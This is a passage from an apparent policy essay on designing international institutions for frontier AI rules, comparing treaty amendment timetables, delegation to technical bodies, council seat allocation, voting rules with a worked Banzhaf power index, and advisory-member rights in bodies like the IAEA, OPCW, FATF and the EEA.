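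A party that disagrees with an adjustment cannot opt out of it except by leaving the protocol, which restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Two past adjustments followed timetables close to the aviation one. The first adjustments, which the parties agreed in London on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). A later set, which the parties adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Each set took about eight months from adoption to taking effect, or at least fourteen months counting the notice before the meeting.

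The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by about the end of the 1990s. The adjustments required them to stop by January 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential.

The procedure is an incomplete model for AI for two reasons. First, it can tighten limits on a listed chemical, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that states must ratify. The parties added hydrofluorocarbons, a family of coolants, this way at Kigali in 2016. An AI treaty modelled on the protocol could lower an existing threshold by adjustment, but would need an amendment to cover, for example, models that a company uses only internally. Second, the parties have in practice adopted their adjustments by consensus, so the protocol's success is little evidence of how an outvoted state would behave.

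The UN Security Council could impose a rule without a new treaty. The UN Charter requires all members to carry out the Council's decisions, and once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order measures that take effect the same day. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 obliged every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A resolution on frontier AI could similarly oblige every state to license large training runs.

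Such a Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The 178 UN members outside the Council would have no vote and could not opt out. Updating or repealing the rule would take another resolution, which any of the five could also veto. Given the US position on global governance, this option is closed for now. Even if that changed, it would suit a single urgent obligation better than a technical standard that needs frequent changes.

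### Rules that bind through the market

A standard can also be voluntary in international law and still be hard to avoid. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, describes how an expert organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes a technical standard and a government then refers to it in legislation. This makes the standard a legal obligation on companies, or at least the easiest way to meet one. The European Union's AI Act takes the second approach. A company that follows standards from the designated European bodies, which often draw on ISO's, is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

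The law sets when the duty begins, and the duty falls on companies that want to sell in that market. Their home state has no duty and may have had no say in the law. A company can avoid the duty by proving compliance another way or by staying out of the market, though few large developers would want to stay out of Europe.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, but only weakly. Article 2.4 lets them depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal, and Roberts and Ziosi note that national rules diverge in practice. Large customers can also demand certification from their suppliers, as big retailers do. This works less well for AI because so many sectors use the same models that no single customer has much leverage. The 50 standards experts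 whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed generally saw low adoption of international AI standards.

Market access has a more basic gap for frontier AI, because it works best on products for sale. A developer does not need access to a foreign market to train a model or use it internally. A government could make market access depend on how a company treats its unreleased models, but it would then need a way to check what happens inside laboratories abroad.

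### What the delays mean for AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR mostly uses software tasks.

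Under the old health timetable, an amendment took 24 months to take effect. If AI models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in that period, growing roughly a hundredfold (2^6.7 ≈ 100) between the vote and the day the rule took effect. The best public models reached about 27 hours in METR's report, so a hundredfold increase would bring them to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

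| Change | Adopted | In effect | Delay | Growth in time horizon over such a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments, London | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 months | about 5 times |
| Ozone adjustments, Vienna | December 1995 | August 1996 | 8 months | about 5 times |
| Aviation standards | March 2022 | November 2022 | 8 months | about 5 times |
| Health amendments, procedural | May 2022 | May 2024 | 24 months | about 100 times |
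| Health amendments, substantive | June 2024 | September 2025 | 15½ months | about 20 times |

These figures depend on the trend continuing, which it may not. They also leave out the negotiations before each vote, which took more than two years for the health amendments.

Some rules would still be useful if models' time horizon grew a hundredfold. The principle that an outside evaluator must test a dangerous model before release could stay in force for decades, but the test itself would soon be out of date. If its hardest task takes a skilled person a week, all models will soon pass, and the test will no longer distinguish between them. A threshold stated in computing operations also becomes outdated, because developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation. So it makes sense to put the principle in the treaty, where change is slow and every state ratifies, and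 the test and the thresholds somewhere easier to change.

### Who writes the technical text

A treaty can fix the threshold in its own text, which gives each state the most control, but then only a new round of ratification can change the number. It can instead put the threshold in an annex that a council or plenary can change, either with an opt-out, as in aviation, or by a binding vote, as in the Montreal Protocol. Such a change would take months. The fastest option is to let a technical body revise the threshold, subject to a veto, as the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would allow in an emergency.

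Experts usually write the first draft of a standard, even when states keep the final vote. Under the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, a government starts the process by proposing a chemical for listing or banning it nationally. A scientific committee then recommends whether to list the chemical, and all the parties decide. The Rotterdam Convention requires consensus for this decision, which then binds all parties, so one government can block a listing that the experts support. Voinov Kohler notes that the agenda for the 2025 meeting included four new chemicals and six "returning" from earlier meetings.

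The WHO delegates more when time is short. Its Director-General alone decides, after hearing from an expert committee, whether an outbreak is an international emergency. The affected state may present its views but cannot postpone the committee's meeting. Klabbers and Morich argue that it would be awkward to leave this decision to each government even if the criteria were clear. The head of an AI body could have a similar power to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold, which would trigger duties that the treaty already sets out for states.

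It is less clear who should draft tests for frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards organisations should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and leave "leading-edge" specifications to newer, faster institutions that work with them. Their interviews centred on fairness in language models, so the argument may not fully apply to dangerous capabilities. Slow revision is a problem in both cases, though. Standards organisations typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), although a committee can start earlier.

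That policy brief proposes that government AI safety institutes draft the standards, and it compares three groupings of countries. It rates a group of like-minded, mostly rich countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive group low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. It rates a group built around the United States and China medium on speed and legitimacy, and high on expertise. These ratings are the brief's own judgements. It recommends the like-minded group for safety thresholds and the inclusive group for matters such as shared methods of interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Most of the world would then have no say on the thresholds, which determine whom the rule restrains.

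### The case against delegation

Delegation weakens consent because a parliament might ratify a treaty and find three years later that its country's companies must meet a threshold it never saw, written by people it cannot remove. Kennedy and Rubio made this complaint about the WHO when they objected to "unelected global actors". Critics also get some support from Klabbers and Morich, who report that governments like loosely organised treaty bodies partly because a formal international organisation may involve stricter control by parliaments and courts at home.

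Critics can add that the work is only partly technical. An expert can estimate how likely a model is to help someone break into a power grid, but how much of that risk to accept in return for an earlier release is a political choice that experts have no special claim to make. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees counted such value-laden questions among the weak points of standards organisations.

Companies could also capture the process. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the developers. A developer could push for a test that its own models pass easily, or for a threshold that its next model would fall just below. Outsiders might not notice, as Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on how standards are made, and for many organisations none on who proposed a standard or helped to write it.

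Defenders of delegation reply that states can consent in advance to a narrow power. The chemicals treaties restrict new annexes to procedural, scientific, technical and administrative matters. Montreal adjustments apply only to listed chemicals, and an emergency limit can expire on a fixed date. Defenders can also point out that a fixed limit can stop providing the protection parliament approved. For example, a parliament might accept a limit of 10²⁴ operations because models below it seem safe, but better training methods could later make such models dangerous.

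I think this last argument is strong, but it only shows that someone must be able to update the threshold. All member states could also do this through a vote that takes effect in eight months, which would be slower but have more consent. The case for letting a technical body act alone is strongest for emergencies and test details, and weaker for the threshold itself.

There is only a partial answer to the worry about capture. Public safety institutes employ their own experts, and a treaty could require the technical body to publish its drafts along with the writers' names and financial interests. But the institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and a veto helps little if council members have to ask the same experts whether a change is sound. Countries without an institute would be in the weakest position, because they could vote on a threshold but would have no independent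 way to judge it.

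## Seats, votes and vetoes

A council will usually have to adopt a frontier AI standard, whoever drafts it. How the council fills its seats and how many members have to agree determine which states can pass a standard and which can block it. Three existing councils illustrate most of the options. The IAEA's Board of Governors oversees nuclear inspections, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervises the ban on chemical weapons, and the Council of the International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Each works alongside a plenary in which every member state has one vote.

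| | IAEA | OPCW | Seabed Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats in late 2026 | 35 | 41 | 36 |
| Who gets them | 13 for the most advanced states, 22 elected by region | All elected by region | 18 by interest group, 18 for regional balance |
| Term | One year (advanced states) or two (elected) | Two years | Four years |
| Usual vote on substance | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Consensus, or two-thirds with no chamber opposed |

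### How a council is filled

A treaty can name the states that always have a seat. The UN Security Council has five such members, and the council that Scher and colleagues designed would begin with only the United States and China. Such a list is clear, but it goes out of date when power shifts, and the states on it can usually block a change.

The IAEA's statute describes which states should sit on its Board without naming them, the method that Trager and colleagues cite. It gives seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and, if any of eight world regions has no member among those ten, to the most advanced member from that region. In practice, 13 members get seats this way. The outgoing Board chooses them every year, but mostly the same states return. *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the negotiations over the Board, quotes an American reference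 in 1969 to "11 de facto permanent members" and a recent Iranian complaint about a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

Governments have never agreed on how to measure "most advanced". In 1988 a working group tested six formulas for allocating seats and concluded that no single factor was enough. An expert group that began work in 1995 largely agreed on which criteria should count, but not on how much weight to give each. A council for frontier AI would probably have the same trouble. The United States and China would qualify by almost any measure, but the next few seats could go to different countries depending on whether the council counted computing capacity, leading models or researchers.

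Suppliers could also claim seats. The IAEA's first Board, in 1957, had two seats for producers of uranium and other source materials. Belgium, one of those producers, had argued that the agency could not exist without the producers. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could make the same argument today about chips and the machines that make them. An amendment that took effect in 1973 abolished the producers' seats.

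The IAEA's plenary elects the other 22 board members under regional quotas. Latin America has five seats, Western Europe and Africa have four each, and Eastern Europe has three. The Middle East and South Asia share two, South East Asia and the Pacific share one, and the Far East has one. The remaining two seats move between regions.

Written quotas became important because an informal promise failed. Mayhew recounts that in 1956 some governments believed they had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East, then a single region, would get one of three unassigned seats. Their candidate lost the first election. In 1961 the plenary approved an amendment to give the region more seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part with every right except a vote, an arrangement that a few governors called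 "second-class membership". The amendment took effect in 1963.

Regional election can also shut out states that belong to no regional group. The IAEA's regional groups decide whom to admit, and a state that no group accepts cannot stand for an elected seat. Seventeen states were in this position in 2023, and twelve still were in September 2026. Israel is one of the hardest cases because Arab states have refused to admit it to the Middle East and South Asia group. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by assigning every member to a region in its founding text, although the dispute over Israel would then delay agreement on that text.

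The original allocation of seats tends to last. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 seats, but it takes effect only once two-thirds of all members accept it. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had accepted it. The requirement was 96 in 2007 and rises as more states join the agency. The amendment also requires 90% of those voting to approve a list that places every member in a region, and nobody has produced a list that could pass.

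### When a major power loses an election

The OPCW reserves no seats for named states. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Eastern Europe has five, Latin America and the Caribbean has seven, the group of Western European and other states has ten, and one seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. The treaty calls for attention to the size of a country's chemical industry and to security interests, as well as to geography. TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy* (2026) mentions in passing that Asian states want more seats.

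A powerful state can therefore lose its seat, as Russia did on the OPCW Executive Council in 2023, when it fell one vote short of the 66 it needed. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026) reported that Russia failed for the fourth time in a row on 24 November 2026, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, welcomed the result and said that a state that violates the convention cannot oversee it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*.

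Sybiha's argument would also apply to AI, since a government that hid a dangerous training run should not help judge whether others comply. But the OPCW can do without Russia on its council more easily than an AI body could do without the United States or China. If either lost an election to the council, it might leave the body and take its developers out of reach of the standards. A reserved seat would prevent that, but it would also keep a government on the council after it broke the rules.

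### Seats for interests

The Seabed Authority gives half its seats to states with particular stakes in mining. The International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026) sets out five groups:

- Group A: four major consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed
- Group B: four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining
- Group C: four major exporters of the same minerals from mines at home
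- Group D: six developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked states, islands and states with large populations
- Group E: eighteen states that balance the regions

The groups have different interests. If seabed mining lowered prices, exporters could lose income, while consumers would gain. An AI council on this model might have separate groups for states with frontier developers, chip suppliers, heavy users of AI, and countries that face AI's risks but have little capacity of their own.

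When a treaty reserves seats for the states with the largest interest in an industry, its definition of interest can have odd results. The council of the International Maritime Organization has 40 seats for 2026 and 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among 20 states elected to IMO Council* (2025). Ten go to the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Council 2026-2027 Elected Setting Stage for Work on Key Issues* (2025) lists Liberia and Panama among them, along with China and the United States. Liberia and Panama qualify because many foreign-owned ships fly their flags. If an AI treaty measured interest by computing capacity, a small country that hosted other countries' data centres could get a seat meant for a leader in AI.

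The Seabed Authority's agreed regional quotas add up to 37, one more than the number of seats, so every region except Eastern Europe takes a turn giving up a seat. That region may send a state to take part without voting. Brazil filled that place in 2013, Italy in 2014 and South Africa in 2015, according to the International Seabed Authority (2023). States also split terms. Germany won a four-year term from January 2027 on the understanding that the Netherlands would have the seat in 2029. Unlike a permanent advisory member, a state that sits out one year in such a rotation can expect to vote again.

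### Ways of voting

*Unanimity* requires every member to vote in favour. Under *consensus*, the chair declares a text adopted if nobody objects, so a government can let a decision pass without endorsing it. One member can still block a decision, so many treaties provide a fallback. *CWC Treaty Article 08* allows the OPCW's plenary to decide by a two-thirds majority if it has not reached consensus after 24 hours. A lone objector then has to bargain knowing that the others can outvote it.

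A *simple majority* is more than half the votes. If all 35 members of the IAEA's Board vote, 18 can carry most decisions. The agency had 182 member states in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026), so about a tenth of them can decide for the rest. A *qualified majority* is a larger share, such as the two-thirds that the OPCW's council needs on matters of substance. At least 28 of the council's 41 members must therefore agree, and any 14 can block a decision.

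The default outcome when a vote falls short can matter as much as the size of the majority required. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another state that it suspects of cheating. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote to stop it, so 11 members can ensure it proceeds by not voting against it. Similarly, an exploration plan recommended by the Seabed Council's expert commission goes through unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority in each of its chambers, reject it, normally within 60 days. An AI treaty could let a technical body's new safety test take effect unless a similarly large majority of its council rejected it. This would prevent a few states from holding up an update, but it would also make it hard for the council to stop a bad one.

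*Weighted votes* give some members more votes than others. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by a research group, describes several such systems. The International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by the size of each economy and requires 85% of votes to amend its rules, which gives the United States alone a veto. In ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, the European Union has about 45% of the votes and each of the other members has about 10%. Intelsat was founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Under its first agreements, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without the Europeans, so they could delay a decision but not prevent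 it.

Under a *double majority* rule, a proposal must pass two counts. Most decisions of the Council of the European Union need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Montreal Protocol also uses a double majority for adjustments, which need separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries.

The Seabed Council goes further and divides most of its members into *chambers*. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (Centre for International Law, 1994), Groups A, B and C are one chamber each, and the developing countries in Groups D and E together form a fourth. If the Council can't reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of those voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it.

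The power to block decisions benefits small chambers far more than large ones. In 2027 Group A will consist of China, Japan, Norway and Russia, and any three of them could stop a decision that the other 33 members supported. The developing countries' chamber will have about 20 members, so blocking a decision will take 11 votes, only two fewer than the 13 that can defeat any two-thirds decision when all 36 members vote. Four richer states in Group E (the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom) will have a vote but no chamber.

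A chamber could let the leading AI states block a standard together without giving each a veto. If the United States and China formed a chamber of two, both would have to oppose a standard to block it, because one of two is not a majority. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose would let either block alone. The chamber would make standards easier to adopt, but each government would have to accept that its rival could side with the rest of the world against it.

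Even generous protection may not persuade a reluctant power to join. The Seabed agreement reserves a place in Group A for the state that had the largest economy when the law of the sea convention took effect. That state was the United States, which has never joined. The International Seabed Authority (2026) records that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out because the Authority rejected weighted voting. That can hardly be the whole reason, since the Nixon administration itself outlined a system of chambers in 1970.

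### Why designs differ

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal (2001) proposed that states deliberately design institutions to fit the problem they face. Their theory of rational institutional design covers five features: who may join, which issues the institution handles, how centralised it is, how members control its decisions, and how easily its rules can change. They attribute differences in these features to the number of states involved, disputes over how to divide the gains, the temptation to cheat, and uncertainty about the world and about one another.

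The theory predicts that each state will have less control as membership grows, and that states that contribute more will have more. It also predicts that governments will insist on more individual control, such as a veto, when they cannot foresee what the institution will have to decide. These predictions conflict for AI. A worldwide body would have too many members to give each a veto, but governments would want one because few can guess what a standard will require of them in five years. The theory fits reserved seats for the leading states better, because their cooperation would be the largest contribution.

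Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2014) explain much of the choice of voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. *Decision costs* are the time and bargaining needed to get enough votes. *Exploitation costs* are the losses a majority can impose on those it outvotes. In a council of 20, a simple majority of 11 can outvote nine members, a two-thirds majority of 14 can outvote six, and under unanimity no member can be outvoted. A higher threshold therefore lowers exploitation costs but raises decision costs.

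Posner and Sykes also argue, in Forethought's summary, that states with similar interests can accept a lower voting threshold, because the majority will rarely want something that hurts the rest. Patient states can also accept a lower threshold, presumably because a government that loses today expects to win later votes. Posner and Sykes therefore predict that groups made up only of rich states will have less demanding voting rules than poor or mixed groups.

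Frontier AI does not meet either condition well. A low capability threshold could burden the United States heavily and Barbados hardly at all. A government that expects the next few years to settle who leads in AI has little reason to be patient, since it might never recover from one lost vote. These are reasons for strict voting rules, but safety tests go out of date quickly, which is a reason for looser ones.

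The best response is probably to use different rules for different decisions, which Posner and Sykes also list as a possibility. A body could require a broad majority to regulate a new activity and a much smaller one to replace an outdated test. There is some precedent in international technical unions, such as those of the 19th century, which were among the first organisations to give up unanimity. Their powers were narrow, and many of their delegates were experts, who minded being outvoted less than diplomats did.

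Evidence from actual organisations modestly supports the theories. Of 266 organisations from after the Second World War, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Blake and Payton, whose research Forethought cites, found unanimity more common in small organisations and in those that deal with security. An AI body with wide membership would be large and deal with security, so its voting rule is hard to predict from this pattern. Forethought also cites a survey in which staff at international organisations thought that consensus rules made their organisation worse at solving problems. The survey measured opinions, and the organisations with consensus rules may simply have had harder problems.

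### Measuring voting power

A member with three times as many votes as another does not necessarily have three times the influence. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who popularised it in 1965, measures how often a member's vote changes the result. A coalition is any set of members that vote yes together, and it wins if its votes reach the required number, called the quota. For each member, one counts the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left. Dividing this count by the total for all members gives the member's share of the power:

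$$\text{power of } i = \frac{\text{count for } i}{\text{sum of the counts for all members}}$$

Suppose that an AI council has five members. A and B, the two leading powers, have 4 votes each, C has 3, and D and E have 1 each. A standard needs 9 of the 13 votes, which is two-thirds rounded up. Nine coalitions can win:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure makes it lose |
|---|---|---|
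| A, B, C | 11 | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 9 | A, B, D |
| A, B, E | 9 | A, B, E |
| A, B, C, D | 12 | A, B |
| A, B, C, E | 12 | A, B |
| A, B, D, E | 10 | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 9 | A, C, D, E |
| B, C, D, E | 9 | B, C, D, E |
| A, B, C, D, E | 13 | none |

A and B each appear seven times in the last column, and C, D and E three times each, which makes 23 in all. A and B therefore have 7/23 of the power each, or about 30%, and the other three have 3/23 each, or about 13%. C has three votes but no more power than D, which has one. A and B together have 8 votes and need one more, which either C or D can supply. If A or B opposes the standard, the other four members have exactly 9 votes, so all four must vote for it.

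If D and E become advisory members, eleven votes remain, and a two-thirds rule requires 8. A and B can reach 8 together, but neither can reach it with C alone, so every winning coalition needs both A and B, and C's votes never change the result. A and B therefore have half the power each, while C keeps its three votes but loses all its power. C had as much reason as D and E to oppose the change.

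If the drafters remove D's and E's votes but forget to lower the quota from 9, nothing can pass unless all three remaining voting members agree, so each has a veto.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Share of possible coalitions that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five vote, 9 of 13 needed | 30% | 30% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 28% |
| All five vote, 7 of 13 needed | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
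| D and E advisory, 8 of 11 needed | 50% | 50% | 0% | no vote | no vote | 25% |
| D and E advisory, 9 of 11 needed | 33% | 33% | 33% | no vote | no vote | 12.5% |

With a simple majority of 7, any two of A, B and C can pass a standard, and D and E never make a difference. A small state that gains a vote in such a council still scores zero on the index. This happened in the council of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. From 1958, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes, and a proposal from the Commission needed 12 to pass. Every other member had two or four votes, so the other members' votes in favour always added up to an even number and could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

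The last column of the table gives the share of all possible coalitions, including the empty one, that can pass a standard. The index only divides power among the members, so it would give three equal shares both to a council that acts easily and to one that hardly ever acts.

### What the index leaves out

The calculation treats every coalition as equally likely, although allies usually vote together. Suppose that in the original five-member council D always votes with A. The pair has 5 votes, and the remaining members have 8 between them, which is too few to pass anything, so the pair has a veto. It also has 50% of the power, compared with a combined 43% when A and D voted separately and neither had a veto.

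Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, made a complaint of this kind after the November vote. He said that countries with shared military and political commitments would hold more than a third of the council's seats, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026). More than a third of 41 is at least 14, the number needed to block a decision of substance. Tarabrin had just lost an election, and allies do not always vote together, but an index based on 41 equal votes would not account for the possibility that they do.

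Control of the agenda also matters. Wolfrum (1995) explains that some questions in the Seabed Authority need two organs, one to propose and the other to decide. The plenary can reject the council's recommendation on such a question, but it must then send the matter back and cannot adopt its own version. The IAEA's plenary can likewise approve the Board's budget or return it with comments. If an AI council had the same right to propose, the plenary might have the final vote on every threshold but never get to vote on the one most of its members preferred.

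A state that can manage without an organisation has influence beyond its votes. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, and its partners in Intelsat had to bargain with that in mind. According to Forethought, the United States gave up some control over Intelsat in return for the public relations benefits of an international organisation. An American threat to leave an AI body would probably carry similar weight under any voting rule, as long as the leading developers were in the United States.

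Many councils also rarely vote. The IMF's board and the OPCW's council try to decide by consensus, so much of the bargaining is over what a member will accept in return for not objecting. Objecting can hurt a state that needs the organisation. In 1956 the Philippines proposed replacing three reserved seats on the IAEA's Board with elected ones, but did not press for a vote, to show that it was willing to cooperate in founding the agency.

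A state with no vote on a council can sometimes use the same pressure to its advantage. For more than thirty years no regional group in the IAEA would admit Kazakhstan, so it could not stand for the Board. Just before the 2025 plenary, Kazakhstan announced that it would run anyway, for a Far East seat that the Philippines expected to fill. Some members feared that the contest would disrupt the meeting. After intensive talks, many on the floor of the hall, they reached a deal, Mayhew writes, and the Far East group later admitted Kazakhstan.

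## Regional members with a voice but no vote

Kazakhstan could bargain for a seat on the IAEA's Board because it was already a full member, with a vote in the plenary. Advisory members of a worldwide AI body, many of them probably regional organisations, would start from a weaker bargaining position. What they could achieve would depend on their advisory rights, which differ widely between existing organisations.

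### Eight separate rights

An advisory member that wanted to change the example rule on testing before release might have any of these rights:

1. to receive the draft rule, and the evidence behind it, in time to study them
2. to attend the meetings that discuss it
3. to speak there
4. to propose text, such as a lower capability level
5. to join the group that drafts the test
6. to stand in the way of consensus, so that the rule cannot pass without a vote if the member objects
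7. to demand a reply, meaning a reasoned answer if the drafters reject its proposal
8. to appeal to someone outside the council after the decision

Most organisations let advisory members inform and persuade the others. Few give them a right to block decisions, demand a reply or appeal, any of which would make them harder to ignore.

The table compares five cases. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators, mainly from the G20 countries. The WHO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) admit territories as associate members, and the EU attends the IMO as an observer. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to them.

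| Right | FATF regional bodies | FSB regional groups | WHO and IMO associate members | EU as IMO observer | EEA states in EU lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive documents | Yes, when members do | Those shared for discussion | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the Commission makes a proposal |
| Attend | Yes, even closed sessions | Own meetings; plenary by invitation | Yes | Yes | Commission's expert groups, not the Council or Parliament |
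| Speak | Yes, for the regional body | In own meetings | Yes | Yes | In the expert groups |
| Propose text | Written comments | Views only | Yes | Usually jointly with EU states | Written comments |
| Join drafting groups | Yes | By invitation | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the Commission's stage |
| Block consensus | No | No | No | No, though EU states can object | Not in the EU; yes in the EEA |
| Demand a reply | No | No | No | No | Can ask for a joint discussion |
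| Appeal | Only jointly, on harm to non-profits | No | No | No | No special right |

### Regional bodies in finance

In 2019 the FATF had 36 countries and territories as members, plus two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Most other countries belong to one of the FATF's nine associate members, which are regional bodies such as those for the Caribbean and West Africa. Under the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), an associate member may attend every plenary session, including the closed ones, and join any working group. Observers such as Interpol have an automatic right to attend only the open sessions. But the plenary consists of the full members alone and adopts standards by consensus, so an associate member's objection cannot block a standard.

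Under the FATF's principles (FATF 2012, updated in 2016), the regional bodies and their member countries receive the FATF's papers, including confidential ones, at the same time as FATF members. Any of these countries may send written comments in its own name, but in meetings its delegates may speak only on behalf of the regional body. A government with an unusual problem can therefore describe it in writing, but can raise it in a meeting only if the other countries in its regional body agree.

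In return, the regional bodies have to endorse the standards the FATF sets, and their member countries agree to carry them out within a reasonable time. Only the FATF sets the standards, and it is the final judge of what they mean. It also checks the quality of the regional bodies' evaluations. If a regional body's report on a country is poor or inconsistent with the others, the FATF treats that country as not assessed. The principles call the relationship reciprocal, and FATF members may attend regional meetings on similar terms, but those meetings cannot change the standards.

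The nearest thing to an appeal is a procedure the FATF created to review unintended harm to charities and other non-profits, since its standards have sometimes led governments to restrict them. Two parties must start the procedure together, and one must be a FATF member, according to the Global NPO Coalition's *UN Special Rapporteurs call for civil society's role in FATF mechanism*. A country in a regional body can be the other party, so it needs a voting member's help to complain. Non-profits cannot start the procedure themselves.

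Since 2024 the FATF has also invited individual countries and territories from the regional bodies as guests. According to AML Intelligence, the first guests were Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal, Jamaica and the Cayman Islands, followed by Barbados, Namibia and Thailand. Barbados's attorney general called the scheme a way to contribute to the FATF's thinking. Guest countries can share their own experience, but few are invited.

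The FSB gives non-members less access than the FATF does. Its charter provides for regional consultative groups. There are six, in which FSB members meet authorities from about 70 other jurisdictions. Each group has one co-chair from an FSB member and one from a non-member. The groups discuss financial risks and the FSB's plans, and their co-chairs can be invited to its plenary. Most participants therefore give their views in a separate regional meeting and rely on someone else to relay them to the plenary, where the FSB makes its decisions. An FATF regional body can answer a bad argument during the meeting, whereas a consultative group may learn of it only afterwards.

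Neither the FATF nor the FSB creates legal duties. The FATF's mandate explicitly rules them out, and the FSB's charter has a similar clause. Their influence comes from peer pressure, public reports and, in the FATF's case, lists of countries with serious weaknesses. If an AI body made legally binding decisions, participation rules like the FATF's would need stronger safeguards.

### Territories and the EU in organisations of states

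Associate membership of a UN agency is mostly for territories that do not run their own foreign affairs. The WHO's constitution lets its plenary decide what rights associate members have, and the plenary did so in 1948. An associate member such as Puerto Rico or Tokelau receives all documents, speaks in the plenary and can propose items for the agenda. It cannot vote in the plenary or its main committees, or sit on the Executive Board, but it can vote in some lesser committees. An associate member can therefore vote on a text while a smaller group is preparing it, even though it cannot vote on the final version.

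Under the IMO's simpler convention, an associate member has the same rights and duties as a full member, except that it cannot vote or serve on the council. Hong Kong, which has one of the world's largest shipping registers, is an associate member, as are Macao and the Faroe Islands. Hong Kong's expertise probably gives it more influence over technical rules than many voting members have. China's vote also gives Hong Kong's interests some protection that an independent state without a vote would lack.

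Only states may join the International Maritime Organization, so the European Commission attends as an observer, even though the EU has extensive shipping laws and all its member states have votes. The member states agree on positions beforehand and often submit papers jointly with the Commission. Because it can coordinate 27 votes, the Commission is far more powerful than its observer status suggests. If an AI body made both the EU and ASEAN observers, they would have equal speaking rights but very different means of influencing decisions.

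### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in the EU's market

The EEA has the most developed system for advising on laws without voting on them, known as *decision-shaping*. Under the EEA Agreement, an EU law passes through these stages:

1. While the Commission is drafting, it seeks advice from experts in the three countries as it does from experts in EU states.
2. When it sends its proposal to the EU's Council, it also sends copies to the three governments. They can comment and can ask for a discussion in the EEA Joint Committee, where they meet the EU.
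3. The Council and the European Parliament amend and adopt the law. The three have no vote in either.
4. The Joint Committee decides whether to add the law to the EEA Agreement, with any adaptations. The EU must agree with the three, who have to speak with one voice.
5. If the decision requires a change in national law, the national parliament may also have to consent.

The three countries' influence is greatest at the start, when a good technical argument can still change the draft, and falls once EU governments begin to trade concessions. Their formal comments are few compared with the number of EU acts added to the agreement. The Joint Committee added 388 acts in about six months up to May 2026, according to Norway's parliament (Stortinget, 2026). A progress report from the Council of the EU (2026) lists joint comments from the three countries on five subjects over roughly the same period,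 including proposed laws on medicines and space. These numbers don't show how often comments succeed, because the comments concerned future laws and the 388 acts were already final. They also leave out the work of experts in committees, which may matter more. The three countries take part in 19 specialised EU agencies, according to the same progress report.

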